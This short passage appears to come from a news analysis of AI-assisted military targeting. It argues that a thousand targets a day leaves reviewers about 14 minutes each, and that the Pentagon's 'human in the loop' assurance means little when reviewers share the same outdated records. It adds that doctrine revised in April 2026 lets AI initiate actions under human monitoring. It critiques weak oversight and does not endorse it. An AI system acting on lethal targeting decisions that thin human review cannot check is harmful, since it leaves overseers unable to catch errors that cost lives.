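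Reviewers need time to check each target properly. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. With ten review teams working nonstop, each target would get about 14 minutes. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but a reviewer who has only the same outdated record will probably approve the same mistake. Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, which could leave reviewers even less time to notice a wrong record.
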